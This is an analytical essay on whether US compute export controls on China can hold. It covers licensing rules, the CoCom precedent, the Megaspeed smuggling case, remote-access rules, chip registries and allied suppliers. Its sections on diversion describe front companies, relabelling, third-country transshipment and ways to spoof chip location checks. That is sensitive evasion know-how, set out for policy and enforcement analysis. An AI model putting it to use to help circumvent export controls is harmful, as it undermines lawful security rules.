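# Can compute export controls hold when rivals' AI models converge?

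## What the controls restrict, and what it means for them to hold

Compute export controls are government rules that forbid firms to sell certain chips, and the machines and materials for making them, to certain countries or buyers without a licence. They are meant to limit access to compute, the processing power that artificial intelligence depends on. The United States has applied such rules to China in roughly their present form since October 2022. Between 1949 and 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales to communist countries through an earlier regime, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Whether either regime "held" depends on what the governments behind it wanted and what the outcome is compared with.

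### Why chips, and whose

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across trillions of words. Almost all of that work is multiplication and addition. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do many thousands of these operations in parallel, far more than a general-purpose processor.

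The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 but never enforced. The rule would have controlled the parameters of the most advanced private models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, so 10,000 of them running continuously would need nearly four months to reach that threshold. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computation per answer than training does, but the computation recurs with every question from every user. A country short of chips might therefore train a good model and still struggle to offer it to many people.

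Few companies can supply any of this. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the largest share of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that supplies data fast enough for thousands of parallel calculations. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits economically, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds them. Japanese and American firms dominate several other steps, such as etching and depositing thin layers of material.

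The whole policy depends on this concentration. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June is based on the premise that the United States and its allies hold an advantage in advanced chips and in the equipment and software for producing them, and that national security requires protecting it. Several countries share that advantage, which is why *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, singles out the Netherlands and Japan as the governments whose rules Congress most wants to bring into line with American ones.

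American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, before the controls, and had fallen to $4.2 billion by 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. These figures exclude American firms' sales to China through third countries, so the true fall may be smaller.

### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it issue a final rule without first asking the public for comments. BIS can therefore tighten or loosen a control quickly.

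A licence requirement can depend on the goods, the destination, the customer or the use. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive goods, and an advanced AI chip on that list may go to a British company without a licence but not to a Chinese one. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the states under an American arms embargo. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named firms and institutes, including Huawei, which need a licence even for many items that other firms in the same country can buy without one. Restrictions on use apply when the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden purpose. That term covers some willful blindness, but the Congressional Research Service observes that it still limits a firm's liability for where its products end up.

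The outcome of a licence application depends largely on the review policy. Officials refuse applications by default under a "presumption of denial" and weigh each sale under "case-by-case" review. In a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS moved certain chips bound for China, up to the level of Nvidia's H200, from the first policy to the second. It expected about 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when they have some chance of success. The review policy therefore affects trade even when officials refuse nothing, and the number of refused licences is a poor measure of how strict a control is. Licences can also carry conditions. For these chips, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples, and the exporter has to certify that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers.

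TSMC, Samsung and ASML are foreign companies, so the controls would not reach very far if they covered only goods made in America. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad. It applies to an item made entirely in another country if the item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant with a major component that is such a product. The item must also be going to a particular destination, buyer or use, and this second condition varies between versions of the rule. When both conditions are met, the foreign maker needs an American licence, even if the item contains no American parts. Because chip factories almost everywhere use some American tools, the rule covers most of the world's advanced chip production.

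In June 2026, BIS fined Bosch about $36 million for failing to obtain American licences for goods made in Germany, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries made sensors and automotive software in plants that contained chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers derived from American technology, and Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would receive the products. Under a 2020 version of the rule, that was enough to require licences. Bosch had not meant to deceive anyone, and BIS blamed a compliance team too small and inexpert to deal with the new rule.

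### CoCom and what replaced it

CoCom relied much more on consent. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a *Texas National Security Review* comparison of CoCom with today's controls, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty because several governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. National representatives met regularly in Paris to negotiate common lists of banned goods, one for arms, one for nuclear equipment, and an industrial list for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Computers came under control in 1958. A related body, ChinCom, handled sales to China.

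CoCom's decisions needed unanimity, and each member applied the lists through its own laws and customs officers. The committee could not fine or sanction anyone, and in the 1980s it had a staff of 14. From 1951, a US law also threatened allies with the loss of aid if they traded in forbidden goods. As the Soviet bloc collapsed, members cut the lists, and they dissolved the committee on 31 March 1994.

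Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, also keeps a common list, but it names no target country, and each of its 42 members decides for itself what to sell. Russia is a member, and in 2022 and 2023 its objections kept new technologies, including chipmaking equipment, off the list. China is not a member. The United States has therefore built its present regime from its own regulations, including the foreign direct product rule, and from separate understandings with a few governments, especially Japan and the Netherlands.

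### From October 2022 to December 2026

The first Trump administration had already aimed export controls at single firms, notably Huawei. The October 2022 rules went further, restricting a class of technology for a whole country. The table lists the main steps since then, drawn from the Congressional Research Service, Miller & Chevalier and BIS notices.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences to send advanced AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China |
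| October 2023 | BIS extends the rules to chips designed to fall just under the 2022 limits, and to Chinese-owned companies outside China |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, widens the foreign direct product rule and lists 140 more entities |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system in three tiers of countries |
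| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it |
| August 2025 | BIS allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds |
| September 2025 | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule, which extends the Entity List to companies that listed firms own by half or more |
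| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year during trade talks with China |
| January 2026 | BIS opens chips up to the level of the H200 to case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, restricts remote access to chips and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

The January 2026 step carried out a December 2025 announcement in which, according to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump allowed H200 sales in exchange for a 25% fee to the government.

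The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns remote access, the practice of renting chips over a network from a data centre in another country. Before it, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent the same chip in, say, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another D:5 country. "Significant" means an aggregate "total processing performance" of 12 million, counted across linked sites, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores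 a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, a small cluster by the standards of companies that train leading models. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for American companies.

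As of 6 December 2026, Chinese buyers face a presumption of denial for the best AI chips, and case-by-case review for large amounts of rented computing and for chips at or below the H200 that ship from the United States. Licence requirements remain for high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking equipment. The Affiliates Rule is suspended until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Congress may add to these restrictions. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to write three more China-focused measures into the annual defence bill, though none had become law.

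### What officials want from the controls

Officials have given several reasons for the controls. BIS justifies the November rule by warning that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, and conduct cyber-espionage. A second aim, according to the Congressional Research Service's account of American policy since 2018, is to slow China's development of competitive capabilities in chips and AI generally. A third, in the words of the January 2026 rule, is to "maintain the United States' technological superiority". In the press release for the November rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency also commits itself to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology, a commercial aim in tension with the controls.

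These aims differ greatly in difficulty. Denying military uses is probably the hardest, because the armed forces get chips first. If China gets only half the chips it wants, the shortage may fall on shopping sites and start-ups while the army gets all the chips it wants. Slowing China's AI industry as a whole is easier, since any general shortage contributes to it. An American lead depends on both countries' progress. It can shrink even while the controls severely restrict China's chip supply, if American progress slows or Chinese engineers find ways to do more with less computing power. It can also persist for reasons unrelated to the controls.

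The aim of the controls also affects how one judges their exemptions. The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or videos for users, on the ground that they pose no comparable security threat. This is sensible if the worry is weapons, but looks more doubtful if the aim is to slow Chinese AI in general, because a company that rents chips abroad for its recommendations may be able to free its chips at home for training.

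Verdicts on CoCom differ for the same reason. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that CoCom clearly failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military peer, since Soviet forces threatened NATO for four decades. If the purpose was to preserve a Western lead in military technology, the verdict is less clear. The West did keep a lead, and Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But he was judging his own programme, and soon afterwards the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. Philip Hanson, in a study of how the Soviets acquired Western technology, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. *Hard Then, Harder Now* puts more weight on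 the Soviet economy, which was bad at absorbing and spreading the foreign technology it acquired. China's economy is much better at this, so any success CoCom had may not carry over to controls on China.

### Tests of whether a control holds

A control could serve any of these aims only by affecting the target's supply of compute and, through that, its progress. That suggests measuring how much compute the target gets compared with what it would have bought freely, how much delay this causes, and whether the delay lasts.

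It is hard to compare China's chip supply with what it would have been under free purchase, because nobody can observe the world without controls. Even a very large number of smuggled chips may be a small fraction of what Chinese firms would have ordered. China's total supply must also include the chips it rents and the chips it makes itself. Part of the shortfall was Beijing's choice rather than the result of American rules. After Washington approved the H20 in 2025, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for their market.

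Suppose all the same that one could estimate the fraction *f* of the free-market stock of compute that the target actually has. If the stock would double every *T* years either way, the controlled country reaches any given level of compute late by

delay = *T* × log₂(1/*f*).

If a country's stock of compute would otherwise double every year, holding it to half of what it would have bought sets it back one year. Holding it to a tenth sets it back about 3.3 years. Large cuts in supply cause fairly modest delays because the stock grows so fast. If the fraction stays constant, so does the delay, even though the gap in number of chips widens every year. These are delays in compute, and the delay in what models can do may be shorter if developers find substitutes for compute, for instance by training on the outputs of a stronger rival model.

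Whether a delay lasts depends mostly on *f*, which rises if smugglers get better or domestic factories catch up, and falls if the rules tighten or the foreign frontier moves further ahead. The Congressional Research Service notes that some critics argue the controls themselves push China to build its own industry. The objection has some merit, but Beijing adopted a plan to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules. Only the extra effort that the controls provoked should count against them.

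Controls can fail in several ways, and a rule that fails in one way may hold in the others. *Leaking* is lawful access through a gap in the rules. When Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not put Honor on the Entity List, so Honor could again buy and license American technology. Until last month, renting chips abroad was widely regarded as another such gap, although Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes "contestable" assertions about whether some of the earlier arrangements were legal. *Evasion* is breaking the rules by deceit. Its most common form is diversion, moving goods to a forbidden buyer through false papers, front companies or third countries. In one case that ended in a guilty plea in 2025, the American software firm Cadence sold chip design tools to a Chinese military university that was buying under another name.

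*Defection* occurs when a government or firm inside the coalition sells what the common rules forbid, or when a government declines to enforce them. Under CoCom, for example, Japanese and Norwegian companies sold the Soviets machinery for milling quiet submarine propellers. *Erosion* occurs when a rule loses its force even if everyone obeys it, because ordinary products overtake its performance threshold, the target learns to make the goods, or the government that wrote it grants exceptions.

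Fixing a leak requires redrafting the rule, evasion requires inspectors, and defection requires diplomacy or threats. Regularly revising the rules may be the only remedy for erosion, and sometimes even that may not work. The remedies also interfere with one another. BIS has mostly responded to leaks by widening the rules, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that widening CoCom's list weakened enforcement and encouraged partners to defect.

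## Smuggled and rented chips

A Chinese company that cannot get a licence for a restricted chip can still use one smuggled into China or rent one in another country. Smuggling was illegal from the start, while renting was widely regarded as lawful until November 2026.

### How a diversion works

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants 800 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would come in 100 servers of eight. Nvidia's distributors would refuse the order, so the people organising the diversion first find another buyer that appears on no government list and has a believable use for the servers. This buyer might be in the United States or in a country where the chips can be exported without a licence. The seller's compliance staff check the buyer's name, ask who owns the company, and ask for a statement of who will use the servers and where.

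The apparently legitimate buyer is often a front company, which exists only to hold an order and a bank account for someone else. Front companies cost little to register, and smugglers can abandon one as soon as a seller grows suspicious. They can also put one front company behind another, so that a check on ownership leads to a second one in a different country.

The goods then go to a third country that can legally import them. Until November, for instance, a Singaporean company could import H100s without an American licence. A data centre or trading firm there poses as the end user. It signs a statement that the servers are for its own use, and it may install a few. Warehouse workers then remove the original labels, a forwarder describes the crates as holding less sensitive goods, and the servers travel as ordinary freight to Hong Kong or mainland China for delivery to the real customer.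 Payment passes through the same companies in the opposite direction.

Most of these steps look like normal trade, and each participant might deal only with the next. A seller who never learned of the plan has usually broken no rule, and the company that lied to the seller may have no assets left to pay a fine.

### The Soviet purchasing lists

The Soviet leadership organised this trade. The fullest public account is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which relies on information that the United States and its allies obtained directly. Much of what the West knew came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who passed the agency's papers to French intelligence in the early 1980s.

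Moscow ran two programmes. In the first, the Military Industrial Commission (VPK) collected requests from the design bureaus of 12 defence industries and turned them into a list of "requirements". An entry could include the item, its priority, the money available and the agency assigned to obtain it, most often the KGB or the GRU, the military intelligence service. One entry from the 1970s was for technical documents on the IBM 370, a mainframe computer that Soviet engineers copied under the name Ryad. Another, from the early 1980s, was for an American machine for testing memory chips. The commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for such purchases, which the Americans valued at $1.4 billion.

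In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, and collectors met about a third of them. The Office of the Secretary of Defense took the unmet two-thirds as a strong sign that export controls, counterintelligence and company security were having an effect. But the list also grew by about 15% a year, which the Office attributed partly to the collectors' success. The one-third figure is a poor measure of how well the embargo on computers worked, because a document alone could meet a requirement. About 90% of the 100,000 documents that collectors gathered each year were unclassified, and many of these were studies and conference papers that anyone could have ordered.

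Under the second programme, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services bought machines and components in volume for Soviet production lines. Computers and chipmaking equipment made up nearly half of the diversions that Western governments detected. American officials identified over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that took part. Trading companies may also have shipped as many as 100 million integrated circuits a year to Soviet and East European customers.

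Private businessmen who knew the electronics trade did much of this work for a fixed fee or a percentage of the price. Soviet officials checked a candidate's contacts, often agreed on the contract in Moscow, deposited a letter of credit and then kept their distance. The diverter set up the front companies, found and shipped the machines, and sometimes installed them too. He could ask for more money if the job became riskier. The Office suggested that customs and trade investigators might achieve more against hired diverters than counterintelligence officers would, because Soviet officials had so little contact with the operation.

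### Richard Mueller and the seven VAX computers

One of these men was Richard Mueller, a West German who had dealt with the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s. By 1978 he was trading almost exclusively with Soviet foreign trade officials, some of them intelligence officers under cover, and he met them in Moscow, out of reach of Western police. At one time he had more than 75 firms in Austria, France, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

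Late in 1983 Mueller tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers, made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation, with related hardware and software. The Soviets valued the VAX, a "super minicomputer", because engineers could design chips on it. Mueller's dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany were the buyers on paper, so the sales appeared to be to customers outside the Soviet bloc. Sweden and West Germany seized much of the equipment on the way.

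The customs services had done well, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense did not claim they had recovered everything. Mueller had by then been making deliveries for at least five years, and in 1985 West Germany and the United States still wanted him for illegal exports.

All of these figures come from a government that was arguing for tighter controls. The same document ends by urging the West to deny the Soviets more equipment, and officials had reason to choose striking numbers. Some of the figures are more reliable than others. The share of requirements met came from the Soviets' own records. The 300 firms are only those that officials had identified, so the true number was probably higher. The 100 million circuits are an upper limit, which the Office hedged with "may". None of the figures measures the fraction of wanted computers that the Soviets received.

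### Megaspeed

The case that dominates the American debate in December 2026 is similar but far larger. It concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, traces its rise in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), partly from reporting by the *New York Times*. By his account, Megaspeed changed hands three weeks after the October 2023 rules extended the controls to Chinese companies abroad. Its ownership passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, who worked at Megaspeed, to a newly registered Singaporean one. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

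At the time, Megaspeed had no customers and had never run a data centre. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. Yet the Chinese technology company Alibaba agreed to be its main customer, financiers supplied billions of dollars, and Megaspeed spent the money on AI chips. Sellers shipped the chips without a licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but chips continued to reach it through Nvidia's other customers. One of these may have been Aivres, previously a primary supplier to Megaspeed. Aivres is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List.

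Investigators have not yet established what Megaspeed did. Some of the chips may have gone into China, which would be diversion in the ordinary sense. Others may have stayed in Southeast Asian data centres and served Chinese customers remotely. If Megaspeed was really a Chinese company behind a Singaporean front, the sales needed a licence even if the chips never entered China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about chip smuggling to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, two days after more than 11 hours of closed questioning in the House. He admitted that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he maintained that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he did not believe Megaspeed was doing so (Huang 2026, *Statement of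 Jensen Huang*). At the hearing he argued that he could not answer for the companies his customers resold to.

That defence rests on what Nvidia believed, but the legal test of "knowledge" is somewhat wider, so the dispute is partly about how many warning signs a seller may overlook. Senators also questioned Jensen Huang about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a relationship that makes his judgement of the company harder to rely on. He told the committee that he had never given her confidential information.

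The government's role is also in question. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that a Republican senator was demanding the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company about Megaspeed. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. At the hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). McGuire saw establishing how many chips were diverted as the hearings' most important objective, but Jensen Huang gave senators no number.

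### The prosecutions

American prosecutors have brought several smaller and better documented cases. In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida in a case involving 400 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, that allegedly reached China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, the defendants used a front company that had "Realtor" in its name but never took part in a property deal.

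The next month the Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that buyers lied about who the chips were for, and that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

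The largest case came in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that many of the servers were then sent to China and that the accused had set out dummy machines to fool inspectors. Most smugglers would not need dummy machines, since inspectors visit few buyers.

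These cases show that diversion happens by the methods described above, and that a single scheme can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They are weak evidence about total diversion, because prosecutors find careless smugglers more easily than careful ones and filed these charges months or years after the shipments.

### How many chips reached China

Customs statistics do not record smuggled goods, so researchers gather evidence of individual deals and then estimate how many they have missed. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist did this in June 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because estimates of the unreported share are mostly guesswork.

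The value of smuggled chips gives a second way to estimate their number. In July 2025 the *Financial Times*, drawing on sales contracts, company filings and people in the trade, reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. An eight-chip server costs very roughly $300,000, or about $37,000 a chip, so $1 billion would buy about 27,000 chips. At that pace, smugglers would bring in over 100,000 a year.

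A much larger sum is linked to Megaspeed. According to a headline that ran above The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang "enabled" over $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. At the same price per chip, that would be about 190,000 chips. But this is a sales figure, and some of those chips may be in Malaysia rather than China.

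These figures all suggest roughly a hundred thousand chips a year or more, but they are not fully independent because several rely on the same kind of press reporting. For scale, Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on about 16,000 H100s. The middle estimate for 2024 would be enough for nearly nine clusters of that size. But smuggled chips arrive in scattered lots for many buyers, so it is hard to assemble a large cluster from them.

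The effect of smuggled chips on the overall delay depends on how much compute China gets from other sources. Suppose legal purchases and domestic chips gave China a fifth of the compute it would have had without controls, and smuggling raised this to three-tenths. If the no-controls total doubles every year, smuggling cuts the delay in compute from about 2.3 years to 1.7. These fractions are only illustrative, but they suggest that large-scale smuggling can shorten the delay by months without eliminating it.

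### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can rent chips abroad without falsifying any documents. A data centre company in Malaysia, for example, lawfully buys and installs the chips. A Chinese developer signs a contract to use thousands of them, uploads its data and code over the internet, and trains a model. It then downloads the model's parameters as a file, which does not go through customs.

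In January 2009 BIS advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore rent out chips to customers barred from receiving them. The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlyTek, which is on the Entity List, rented access to A100s through third parties, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. By 2026 renting had become "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

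Congress tried to close the gap first. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority to foreigners' use of controlled goods over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The rule BIS published on 19 November reaches a similar result under its existing powers. It narrows the old opinion without abolishing it, and it works by controlling the chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a chip must get a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that serves Chinese companies above the threshold.

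The obligation continues after the first sale. Morrison Foerster explains that an operator that bought chips for European customers needs a licence to hand them to a Chinese tenant later, even if it had no part in the original export. A chip also remains controlled inside a foreign-made server, however small its share of the server's value. Existing operators that miss the February deadline for a licence "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat only to those that plan to expand.

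One of several remaining gaps is that unlinked sites count separately toward the threshold of roughly 760 H200s. A Chinese developer could therefore rent 700 from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them exceeding it. Training one very large model that way would be awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but the developer could easily divide separate experiments or users' questions among the sites.

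American rules also leave a gap at home, because they do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms in the United States. Suppliers could therefore sell to Aivres without a licence, although its Chinese affiliate Inspur is on the Entity List. McGuire calls this a loophole, and such a firm might resell the chips abroad, as Aivres may have done with Megaspeed. The new rule applies only when chips are exported or transferred abroad, which leaves a related gap for chips that stay in American data centres. The Remote Access Security Act would deal with some foreign use of computing hosted in the United States, and the Institute for Security and Technology expects this to require stricter identity checks on cloud customers.

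The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much Chinese companies stand to lose. According to its unnamed sources, Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If the time needed for a release were inversely proportional to the computing available, a doubling would mean that about half of Moonshot's compute is abroad. This inference is crude because staff, data and ideas also affect the pace of releases, and Moonshot might instead release smaller models at the old pace. The 12-month forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule allows licences and modest rentals, and some operators may evade it undetected.

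A successful licensing rule for rented chips would probably also increase smuggling. A developer that could rent H200s in Malaysia had little reason to pay a smuggler's premium for the same chips, but it would have more reason to do so once renting required a licence.

### Diversion then and now

A single smuggled sample could lead to large-scale Soviet production of a chip. American officials traced most Soviet integrated circuits to Western originals, and one Soviet microprocessor, the KR580IK80A, was a modified Intel 8080A with nearly the same part number. The Office of the Secretary of Defense already expected copying to become harder as circuits grew more complex, and an H100 has 80 billion transistors. A Chinese firm that obtains one cannot simply have it copied, so it needs large numbers of the chips.

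That makes today's diverted shipments bulkier, but not by enough to stop them. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. The 140,000 chips in the middle estimate for 2024 would fill 17,500 servers weighing about 2,300 tonnes, which a couple of dozen cargo jets could carry. Once running, the servers would draw nearly 180 megawatts. That would be hard to hide from a utility, but American inspectors could easily miss it because they have no right to enter a Chinese data centre uninvited.

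Chips should be easier to trace now than in the 1980s, when memory chips were anonymous commodities that trading firms could buy by the million from any of dozens of makers. Nvidia designs most of the world's data-centre chips, and each one carries a serial number and a secret key that can be used to verify its identity. But Nvidia sells to server makers, distributors and cloud companies, which sell to others, so it doesn't control who ends up with the chips. Nvidia reportedly stopped selling to Megaspeed, for example, but Nvidia's customers continued to.

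Soviet buyers were probably better organised than Chinese buyers are. The KGB directorate for science had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad, and some 1,500 GRU officers abroad also collected technology as part of their duties. CoCom had a staff of 14 and relied on its members' customs and intelligence services. No published evidence suggests that Beijing keeps anything like the VPK's lists for AI chips. It may not need to, because Chinese technology companies have plenty of money, whereas Moscow had to ration its hard currency, and traders will supply a rich customer without an intelligence service organising them.

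American enforcement is thin where it matters most. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that BIS had only one export control officer covering both Southeast Asia and Australia. Washington relies instead on the compliance departments of the companies that profit from the sales. McGuire thinks Megaspeed illustrates the risk of this arrangement, whatever investigators conclude about what Nvidia knew. Huang argued that no company could stop smuggling alone and asked for a partnership with the government.

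### Registries and location checks

One proposed remedy is a registry of advanced chips. Sellers would record the serial number, owner and location of every chip, and owners would report each resale or move. Inspectors would then visit a sample. If a fraction *p* of the chips on an owner's list is missing, a random check of *n* chips finds at least one gap with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5% of an owner's chips are missing, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of discovering it, whether the owner has 1,000 chips or 100,000. Each site therefore needs few inspectors, but there are many sites, and inspectors need the host government's permission to enter them. The dummy servers in the New York indictment suggest that counting boxes and reading labels is not enough, and that an inspector would have to verify each chip's identity electronically.

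A location check could replace some of these visits. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after *t* seconds means the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A slow connection can make the chip appear farther away than it is, but never closer. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a Singapore server in less than 17 milliseconds, while one just across the border in Malaysia could reply in two or three.

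The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require such a mechanism in exported chips. Nvidia has built its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang presented to the Senate as a way to detect smuggling. But the fleet-monitoring software Nvidia announced in December 2025 was optional, and a smuggler would not choose to install it.

Smugglers could evade even a compulsory check. Someone who extracted a chip's key could leave a small device in Malaysia to answer the check while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Extracting keys from well-protected hardware is difficult, though, and might not be worth doing for thousands of chips. Disconnecting the chip would be simpler, but the missing reply would alert the seller, who could refuse to supply that customer again. That penalty would matter to a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but not to a shell company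 that was going to disappear anyway.

Foreign buyers also have reason to dislike chips that send information to an American company, as Beijing's security objections to the H20 suggest. Nvidia has argued that hidden controls in its products would create openings for hackers. A check that only measures distance is much less intrusive than a remote off-switch, but a foreign government may not trust that the chip does nothing else. Some customers might buy Huawei's chips instead, in which case American firms would lose sales and Washington would have no information about those buyers. The same technology might one day help verify a treaty on AI, which would require even more foreign trust.

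Neither remedy deals with renting. A chip in Malaysia that trains a model for a Chinese company is at its documented location and would pass every test. Only the operator knows who the customer is, so the remote access rule will depend on operators' records and on somebody checking them. A new registry also would not automatically cover the chips that smugglers have already brought into China, which will keep working there for years.

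## Allied suppliers

Chinese companies don't need to smuggle goods that they can lawfully buy from another country. American limits on chips and chipmaking machines therefore depend on what the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments allow, much as the CoCom embargo depended on the British, French, West German and Japanese governments.

### The temptation to sell

Suppose three countries each make a machine that a rival power wants for its army. If all three sell, each earns $2 billion. If only one sells, it earns $6 billion. Any sale strengthens the rival, and each country puts the harm to its own security at $4 billion, whether one country sells or all three do. If all three refuse to sell, each neither gains nor loses, while open trade leaves each $2 billion worse off, so they would all choose the embargo if they could decide together.

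Each of the three countries does better by selling, whatever the other two do. If the other two refuse to sell, it comes out $2 billion ahead by selling. If another country is already selling, the harm happens anyway, and refusing only gives up the profit.

More generally, a supplier will respect an embargo that the others respect only if

*h* + *p* > *M*,

where *h* is the harm it would suffer from the sale, *p* is any penalty for breaking ranks, and *M* is what it would earn as the only seller. This has to be true of every supplier, because one seller is enough to equip the rival. A control on goods that several countries make is therefore only as strict as its least willing supplier. *M* also rises each time a competitor drops out, so the last country still free to sell has the most to gain.

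Companies have even less reason than governments to hold back, because they collect *M* and bear almost none of *h*. A government that wants to keep an embargo therefore also has to police its own exporters.

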